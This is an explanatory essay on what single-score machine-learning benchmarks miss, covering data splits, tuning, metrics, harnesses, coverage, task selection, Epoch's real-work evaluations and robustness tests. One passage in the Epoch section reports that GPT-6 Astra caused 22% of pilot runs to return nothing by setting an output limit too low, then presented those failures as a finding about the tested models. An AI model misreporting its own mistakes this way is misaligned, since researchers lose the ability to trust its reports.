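# What single-score machine-learning benchmarks leave out, and why results from different studies are hard to compare

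## What a benchmark score is and what it depends on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of test data or tasks, and a metric, that researchers use to compare these programs or the methods behind them. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs or behaviour into a number. This number is most often accuracy, the share of test cases the system answers correctly. For an agent, which uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, accuracy is the share of tasks it completes.

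*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem to learn, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries. Its example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits. The problem is to tell which digit, from 0 to 9, a small grey image shows. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. In February 1999 its entries ranged from a simple linear classifier, which got 12% of the test images wrong, to a combination of neural networks, which got 0.7% wrong. Current methods get about 0.13% wrong, and researchers regard the problem as essentially solved.

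### Why the test data stay apart

A model can score perfectly on examples it has already seen by memorising them. Benchmark makers therefore divide their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which researchers use to score it. Many studies also set aside a validation set for decisions made between training and testing, such as which of several versions of a model to keep.

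*Including STDP to eligibility propagation in multi-layer recurrent spiking neural networks* (2022) reports a speech-recognition experiment on TIMIT, a collection of recorded American English sentences from the late 1980s. The researchers used 3,696 sentences for training, 400 for validation (choosing the settings) and 192 for testing. The makers of TIMIT had fixed the 192 test sentences but had not separated training sentences from validation sentences, so the researchers split them at random. Another laboratory would make its own split, and the two would then report scores on the same test set after training and tuning on different sentences.

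What a test score estimates is easiest to see in symbols. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, the score is an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the metric applied to a single case. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $\hat{R}$ is the error rate, and accuracy is $1-\hat{R}$. Researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average over the whole population from which the test cases came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from $\hat{R}$. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the score is still about one percentage point.

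Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate reaches no further than the population that supplied the test cases. And in practice the condition of independence rarely holds in full. Popular test sets go through tens of thousands of evaluations, and researchers adjust their next model in the light of the last result. Hardt and Recht quote a textbook from 1973 that already warned against "training on the testing data". (Moritz Hardt argues elsewhere that the ranking of models survives this treatment much better than the scores do.)

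### What happens in a training run

Most systems on today's leaderboards are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The software first sets the weights to small random values, a step called initialisation. It then runs a batch of training examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times.

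The learning rate sets how big each shift is. If it is too large, the network keeps overshooting and may never settle. If it is too small, the network is still far from a good solution when time or money runs out. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training and the network does not learn from the data. Batch size and the number of layers are also hyperparameters. Theory gives only rough guidance on good values, so researchers train the network repeatedly with different settings and keep whichever does best on the validation set. Their tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the computation they use to try them.

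A benchmark score depends partly on chance, through the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples and any other random choices in training. Repeating a run with the same seed and software should give the same or nearly the same network, while changing the seed gives different weights and usually a slightly different score.

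During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, each of which is a complete model that could be scored. Accuracy on the validation set tends to climb and then level off, and sometimes it falls as the network picks up quirks of the training data. Researchers therefore have to choose a stopping rule, which sets when training ends and which checkpoint to use.

A single training method can produce many models. Training with twenty hyperparameter settings, five seeds per setting and ten checkpoints per run produces 1,000 models, and a paper may report the accuracy of only one.

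### Finished models and training methods

The image-recognition contests of the 2010s compared training methods. Every entrant could train on the same labelled images, and the main interest was in whose method used them best. Testers mostly receive language models, the networks behind chatbots, already trained. Each developer chooses its own training text, and the tester only sends questions and marks the answers.

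The protocol causes different problems for claims about a training method and claims about a finished model. The evidence for a method comes from one trained model or a handful, so a lucky seed, a bigger tuning budget or a generous stopping rule can make the method look better than it is. Much of this doesn't matter for a finished model, because the customer gets the same model that was tested, including any benefit from luck in training. The main concerns are then how the questions are worded, how many attempts the model gets, what software marks the answers, and whether the test questions were in the training text.

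In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that testers neither know nor control what data a model was trained on, and that a worse model that scores higher "may have simply crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes training each model further on the same task-specific data before the test. This restores part of the common basis for comparison that the image contests had, but only for models whose makers allow outsiders to train them further.

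### Four things behind one number

One can write a score as a function of four things:

$$\text{score} = F(\text{system or method},\ \text{data},\ \text{metric},\ \text{protocol})$$

The protocol is everything else about how the score was produced, including tuning, seeds, length of training, prompts and software. Readers can attribute a difference between two scores to the system only if the other three factors, including the protocol, are equal or nearly equal.

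The oldest benchmark in the field shows how much a score can depend on the data and on how a method is trained and tuned. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, of Bell Labs, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and put them on punch cards. They used the cards to check a method by Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning, who had reported 78.4% accuracy. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that the method's accuracy on the new characters was 19.6%. Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained on the writing of 40 people, tested on that of the other ten, and tuned his hyperparameters. By Hardt and Recht's account, this raised accuracy to about 40%.

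The same method therefore had three scores. It scored 78.4% on one set of data and 19.6% on another, and the second score doubled to 40% when the protocol changed but the characters stayed the same. The figures don't show how much of that gain came from the tuning and how much from the new split. Chao Kong Chow then reached 58.3% on the same characters with the same split, so the difference between his score and Bledsoe's 40% finally reflected mostly the difference between their methods.

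Even the metric, which looks like the safest of the four because papers print its formula, can be computed in different ways. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of programs that mark which pixels of an image belong to a target, lists choices that can alter the score without changing the formula: whether a pixel exactly at the threshold counts, what to do with images that contain no target, and at what point to average. Suppose the metric is the share of target pixels found, and a program finds 5 of 10 in one image and all 990 in another. Its score is 75% if averaged over the two images, but 99.5% if the pixels are pooled first.

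A published score depends on two separate choices: which qualities to measure and how to measure them. To see the difference, suppose two speech recognisers are tested on the same 1,000 spoken commands.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the same commands with street noise added | 84% | 62% |
| Accuracy for native speakers (800 commands) | 91.25% | 96% |
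| Accuracy for speakers with a foreign accent (200 commands) | 85% | 66% |
| Cost per command | 0.4 cents | 0.1 cents |

A leaderboard that ranks systems by accuracy gives A and B the same rank. A is more robust, meaning that its performance drops less when conditions change. A also has higher worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group for which a system does worst. A scores 85% on this measure and B scores 66%. B costs a quarter as much, which at a million commands a day is $1,000 instead of $4,000. For a product that native speakers use in quiet rooms, B may well be the sensible purchase.

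The row for accents is also realistic. The makers of TIMIT recorded a few speakers with foreign accents but left them off the published disc, so no score on TIMIT could have revealed this kind of gap. Netflix's competition is a well-known example for cost. In 2006 the film-rental company offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its recommendations. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang report that Netflix never used it because the gain did not seem worth the engineering effort.

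A score depends on how the measurement was done as well as on which qualities were measured. Suppose A's 90% is the best of twenty seeds after a search through 200 hyperparameter settings, and B's 90% is from a first run with default settings. The finished models are still level, but the methods behind them probably are not, since B's has not been tuned and might improve if it were. Adding rows to the table would not correct for this, because every row comes from the same runs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software, in which the benchmark defines what to measure and the harness, the program that gives a model the questions and marks its answers, defines how to measure it. A sound metric still gives unreliable results if the software is fragile.

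Studies disagree about how much an agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps (sometimes called the harness). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model under different scaffolds on a small set of software-repair tasks. Papers routinely present gains of 2 to 4 points as progress. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools results from many benchmarks, finds a smaller effect. It estimates a fixed effect for each model and each scaffold, allowing for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The model effects span 0.451 on the raw score scale and the scaffold effects span 0.087, about a fifth as much. Differences between benchmarks account for three quarters of the variation in scores.

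These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the average difference over many benchmarks can be modest while the difference on one of them is very large. If the raw scores are shares of tasks completed, 0.087 is nearly nine percentage points, enough to reverse a lead of 2 to 4. The choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold, but a reader still can't trust a narrow lead without knowing the scaffold.

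### How single scores took hold

Highleyman's punch cards went out by post, probably in fewer than twenty copies, and most of the field forgot them. Shared test sets became common only in the late 1980s, largely because funders had grown tired of AI projects that promised more than they delivered. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a speech-recognition programme. The government's standards institute would make shared datasets, including TIMIT, and Wayne would judge progress by the scores. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their chapter *Datasets*, quote the linguist Kenneth Church, who called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Researchers had at first objected to two tests a year, but they were soon running their own every hour.

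Accounts differ on whether a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark helped to cause a long funding drought or to end one. According to Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the best AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods on the benchmark, and this result helped to bring on the drought. In the chapter that Hardt wrote with Barocas and Narayanan, the benchmark helped to end a drought that had already begun. The chapter is more reliable on speech research, and Orr and Kang also date DARPA's return to 1986. But the same test could easily have helped the statistical methods gain funding at their rivals' expense.

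Benchmarks appealed to researchers partly because they saved the work of collecting data. David Aha, a doctoral student in California, began sharing datasets over the internet in 1987, and anyone with a new algorithm could then test it on existing examples. The results were public, so researchers could compare their own with them and use them to settle arguments. The position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the three decades before 1987 as a time of competing theories of intelligence with no shared standard for deciding between them. A score on a common test let the field measure what systems could do without resolving that philosophical dispute.

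The habit peaked with ImageNet, whose organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, including 118 dog breeds. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians wanted test sets kept secret, but the field progressed even though researchers put them online.

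Language models are hard to evaluate with a single test set, because one model can attempt almost any task and no test set covers them all. Suites such as HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) therefore use many tasks and several metrics. Single scores still remain popular, and Hardt's essay describes chief executives telling shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

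## Which tasks a benchmark covers

Coverage is the share of the tasks a person cares about that a benchmark's test cases represent. TIMIT contains recordings of American English sentences, so a TIMIT score doesn't show how well the same program would handle a phone call in Spanish. Calculating coverage as a percentage requires a full list of the tasks that matter, which nobody has for most abilities.

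Benchmark coverage can be measured for paid work because the US government keeps a catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks for AI agents to this catalogue. Together they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. At least one task has five or more test prompts in 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor recruits experts to write training and test material for AI developers, so it gains from finding gaps, and its map leaves out benchmarks that models have nearly solved. Both facts probably lower the 5% figure, but hardly enough to hide coverage of most of the economy.

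Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955 for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. Mathematical reasoning in a language model is another such quality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Models that do well on one maths benchmark should also do well on other maths benchmarks (convergent validity), and scores on these benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for different abilities (discriminant validity). If a maths benchmark ranked models in the same order as a history quiz, it would probably be measuring something broader than maths.

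A test can have good coverage but poor construct validity. For example, a multiple-choice exam might cover every topic in a medical syllabus but mostly measure skill at eliminating wrong answers.

### Too few tasks and too few metrics

A benchmark can be narrow because it has too few tasks or too few metrics, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, 2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) are suites of English-language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each suite has a leaderboard that ranks models by their average score. Going from one task to eight broadened what researchers tested, but the average still did not measure cost or show which groups of people a model served badly. The comparison of two speech recognisers in the previous section included figures for noise, accents and cost, but covered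 only one task.

| | One metric | Several metrics |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | MNIST error rate | Spoken commands: accuracy, noise, accents, cost |
| **Many tasks** | SuperGLUE average | HELM |

Even the bottom right corner of the table offers no guarantee, since a suite can have many tasks that all resemble one another.

### The argument against general benchmarks

GLUE's makers presented it as a test of general language understanding, and many researchers treated ImageNet as a test of general visual ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can measure either ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms cover arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

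1. A benchmark consists of particular data and a particular metric. It is finite, and its makers' choices shape it.
2. A score can stand for a general ability only if the tasks represent that ability. Somebody therefore has to choose them systematically, or from a theory of what the ability consists of.
3. The makers of the "general" benchmarks chose largely by convenience.
4. Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem, because knowledge of the world is open-ended and every dataset reflects a time, a place and a point of view.
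5. So a high score shows that a model can do the included tasks, and claims about general ability go beyond the evidence.

The two cases that Raji and colleagues examine support the third premise well. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They did not map the skills that language understanding requires, and they neglected pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence means.

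For the fourth premise, Raji and colleagues cite a count showing that 45% of the photographs in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States and about 1% from China. Another study they cite found that a collection built from Hindi search terms would contain very different pictures of a "wedding" and of "spice".

The fact that a benchmark is finite proves little by itself. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions, but only because the pollster knows who the voters are and can sample them at random, which nobody can do with "all acts of understanding language". The argument therefore rests mostly on the second and fourth premises. The third describes how people built certain benchmarks, and later ones could do better.

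The second premise is open to challenge. Suppose that models which do well on one test usually do well on unrelated ones too. The latent factor model, which psychologists use for intelligence tests, expresses this as

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ (measured from that benchmark's average), $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If the equation fits, a modest set of tests can estimate $\theta_i$ without covering every task. That would be real evidence for a general ability of some sort. But the fit extends only to the benchmarks in the analysis, and a model with a high $\theta_i$ can still do badly on a task with a small $\lambda_j$ or a large $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

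### Ranking for a stated purpose

Most people who consult a benchmark want to choose a system for one job, such as transcribing speech or helping with code. They do not need to measure general ability, so the benchmark only has to rank the candidates on that job. Its makers can state the job and collect test cases from it, so it does not matter that no list of all possible tasks exists.

Raji and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and regard the early government tests of speech recognition and machine translation as sound practice. The disagreement is narrower than their paper's title suggests, and concerns claims like Microsoft's announcement in January 2021 that a model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE marked "an important milestone toward general AI".

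One weakness of the reply is that some purposes need an absolute standard as well as a ranking, so the top-ranked model may still not be accurate enough to trust. Kiri Wagstaff, whose 2012 critique Raji and colleagues quote, observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more.

### How often the winner changes

If a benchmark's purpose is vague, the choice of tasks can decide the ranking. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured how much this choice matters in several suites. For SuperGLUE, they took the scores of 55 models on each of its eight tasks, then ranked the models by their average score on every possible subset of the tasks. This shows which models would have won if the suite had included fewer tasks. They applied the same idea to VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, and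 to the Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs.

| Suite | Models | Tasks in each subset | Possible subsets | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 55 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| SuperGLUE | 55 | 4 | 70 | 6 |
| VTAB | 32 | 1 | 19 | 12 |
| VTAB | 32 | 2 | 171 | 20 |
| Long Range Arena | 11 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Of the 32 image models compared on VTAB, 20 rank first on at least one pair of tasks. The places below first vary even more with the choice of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four SuperGLUE tasks produce almost 60 different top-three rankings.

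On the Long Range Arena, the BigBird model has the best average across the five tasks in the analysis but doesn't come first on any of them. Removing the task about nested operations on lists puts the Sparse Transformer first, and removing the path-tracing task instead puts the ordinary Transformer first. It is reasonable for an average to reward all-round competence, but a user who needs a model for only one of these tasks would do better with one other than BigBird.

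Dehghani and colleagues compare whole rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. The average correlation between a single SuperGLUE task and the overall score is 0.648. Without ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that the rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs, so on average a single task orders about 82% of model pairs as the full suite does.

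Part of the cause is that most of GLUE's tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text. This favours Transformers, which can process both texts together. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other equally plausible tasks might have encouraged different designs.

The number of different winners somewhat overstates the problem. It ignores the margin of each win, and many of the 55 language models are variants of one design, so a few changes in first place may reflect little more than the choice of random seed. The count also includes suites of one or two tasks, which no one would publish. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of task selection has limits. In a smaller comparison of designs, three never reached the top five under any of the task selections they list. Suites are much better at ruling out weak models than at identifying the best one.

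The models in that analysis are now old, but later research on other systems has found similar results. *SELECTOR* (2022) reports that statistical comparisons of optimisation algorithms give inconsistent results when the benchmark changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines whether a subset of an agent benchmark's tasks can reproduce the ranking from the full set. Random subsets do this fairly well on average, but in the worst case, on the science-coding benchmark SciCode, the correlation with the full ranking was slightly negative (−0.19). Choosing tasks of medium difficulty raised the worst case on SciCode to 0.56. Very easy and very hard tasks help little in ranking agents because nearly every agent gets the same result on them.

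*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) likewise uses an algorithm to choose datasets, aiming to preserve the ranking from the full set. Such methods reduce the computation needed to run a suite, but they can't improve its coverage because they treat that ranking as correct.

### How benchmark makers define and sample

The case against general benchmarks in 2021 relied on two famous examples, while *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445. They then recorded how each paper defined the quality it set out to measure, where its test questions came from, how it scored the answers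 and what it claimed.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Took test questions only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Took some of their questions that way | a further 27.0% |
| Used random sampling for at least some questions | 17.1% |
| Marked at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
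| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a quality whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness", and a definition does little to settle that kind of disagreement. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The charge that benchmark tasks are chosen for convenience is partly right. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was available, but 55.2% chose at least some questions by first mapping out a range of tasks and then picking from it. Using convenient data can leave gaps in what a benchmark tests, and these are easy to miss. For example, several benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators, and its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those problems is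 therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

Random sampling also matters because the standard error in the previous section, about one percentage point for 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy, assumes that the cases are independent draws from the population of interest. If a benchmark's makers picked the cases by hand or for convenience, the formula leaves out the error from picking unrepresentative ones.

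Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as a worked example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it scores models by whether their answers exactly match the correct ones. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues also want a clearer case for treating results on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning", since a benchmark that is valid for a narrow claim may not be valid for a broader one.

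The review covers only conference papers, so it misses the benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024. Most papers had one main reviewer. Where two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

More recent evidence suggests that the flaws persisted after the review period. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks frequently find faulty marking software, leaked questions and missing statistical tests. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI announced its verdicts on four more benchmarks. One passed and three were flawed, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

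### A tie on the index and a shortfall at work

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

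In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies, and that 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the previous round, both averaging 65%. The items they satisfied may be the easy ones, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to a safe handover. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

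Two models can reach the same total on the index through opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index scores of the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in maths, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

The index also leans towards work that is easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models do better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement, and most benchmarks consist of jobs that a program can grade. Two models could easily perform equally well on clearly defined jobs and very differently on open-ended ones. This probably helps explain why models at the top of the index still fall short of an employee's standard, but the comparison can't prove it because Epoch changed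 both the metric and the tasks.

The October round had only 11 tasks, by Mantell and Stewart's count, so a 50-point improvement on one task raises the average by 4.5 points. Suppose one model beat another by 15 points on average, and the gap varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap would be $25/\sqrt{11} \approx 7.5$ points, and a 95% interval would run from about 0 to 30. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would run from 6 to 24. Epoch also chose the tasks instead of drawing them at random, so strictly, even these intervals apply only to work very similar to those tasks.

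The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, so the average score on the remaining tasks is a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

A set of tasks this small is much better for refuting a broad claim than for ranking models. One failed task is enough to show that a model can't yet do everything an Epoch employee does, and in the October round Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. Ranking models on office work in general would require many more tasks from many more offices.

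A larger test from November 2026 does rank the models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their 206 tasks, despite doing poorly in software engineering. They chose tasks from fields where they expect the best models to earn the most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Astra's first place is compatible with Epoch's result, since a model can do better than other models and still do worse than an employee. GDPx is relevant to a trading firm, but Epoch's 11 tasks are probably more useful to a small research group, despite their imprecision.

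## Robustness to changed conditions

A robust system keeps most of its accuracy when conditions differ from those of the ordinary test. One can measure this as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy under normal conditions}}$$

The two speech recognisers compared earlier both scored 90% on clean recordings. With street noise, A fell to 84% and B to 62%, so $R$ is 0.93 for A and 0.69 for B. $R$ does not measure how accurate the system was to begin with. A recogniser that scores 20% both with and without noise has an $R$ of 1 but is still useless, so $R$ is only meaningful alongside accuracy on clean recordings.

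### What can change

A system can be robust to one kind of change and fragile under another.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Natural distribution shift | A clinic uses a type of eye camera that was absent from the training data |
| Corruption | Fog, blur or pixelation spoils a photograph |
| Rewording | A customer writes "please end my plan" instead of "I want to cancel my subscription" |
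| Deliberate attack | Someone computes a tiny change to an image that makes the network misread it |
| None (inconsistency between runs) | An agent gets the same request twice and succeeds once |

Nothing changes in the last row, so inconsistency is strictly a separate problem, although it looks much the same to a user. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues recall in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that New York City's chatbot for businesses gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

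Corruption and attack call for different measures. Bad weather and cheap cameras spoil images without regard to the network, so average accuracy over many corruptions is informative. An attacker looks for the single change that does the most damage, so what counts is the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the two as

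$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, $c$ a corruption drawn from a set $C$, and $\delta$ an added distortion smaller than a budget $b$. Suppose a network gives the right answer for 999 of 1,000 slightly altered copies of a photograph. Its average accuracy on them is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

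*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work showing that a network can resist random noise and still be open to adversarial attack. The two kinds of robustness are still partly related. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against such attacks that other researchers had already bypassed. It still reduced how often a network changed its answer under small everyday changes, such as a slight shift in brightness, by 41%.

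### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is a standard test of how well networks classify corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that add 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The types fall into noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital faults such as pixelation. Researchers can train their networks on ordinary images but should not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles types of damage absent from its training data.

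Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

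The mCE is the mean over the 15 corruption types. A network with an mCE of 77% makes roughly 77 errors on corrupted images for every 100 that AlexNet makes. A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much corruption raises the error.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
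| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 is more accurate than DenseNet-121 on clean images but less accurate on corrupted ones, so a leaderboard of clean accuracy ranks them in the wrong order for outdoor use. ResNet-50 nearly halves AlexNet's error on clean images, but its error rises slightly more than AlexNet's when the images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

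That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by percentage points lost. Take two invented networks with similar figures. Corruption raises the older one's error from 44% to 78% and the newer one's from 24% to 60%. The newer network loses 36 points of accuracy and the older one 34. But the newer network keeps 40/76 of its accuracy ($R$ = 0.53), while the older one keeps 22/56 (0.39), so by this ratio the newer network is clearly more robust. Papers that report a "robustness score" can therefore rank the same two networks differently even when their error rates are identical.

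The 2019 paper on attacks and common perturbations points out that ImageNet-C leaves out rotations, shifts of position and objects that partly block the view.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

One common explanation for why models fail in real use is that they learn to rely on the wrong clue from their training data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped on the ordinary test, so any network with the best possible score would have used it. If this explanation is right, two networks trained in the same way should have the same fault.

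D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models with equal scores on the ordinary test often don't perform equally well when conditions change. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on that test but work differently inside. The test can't distinguish between these models, so chance details of training determine which one a laboratory gets.

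Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ the rate is 0.3 a day, and with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$ it is also 0.3, so the two cases look the same in data from the first weeks. But in the model, infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first case and 40% in the second.

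With neural networks nobody can write down the rival solutions like this, so D'Amour and colleagues produce them by experiment:

1. Train the same network many times on the same data, and change only the random seed.
2. Check that the resulting models have nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test.
3. Run all of them on stress tests, which are tests with deliberately changed conditions.
4. See whether the models spread out, and whether ordinary accuracy predicts which ones do well.

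The main experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. The BiT copies all began from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random seeds and starting values used in the final stage of training. The stress tests were ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

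| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

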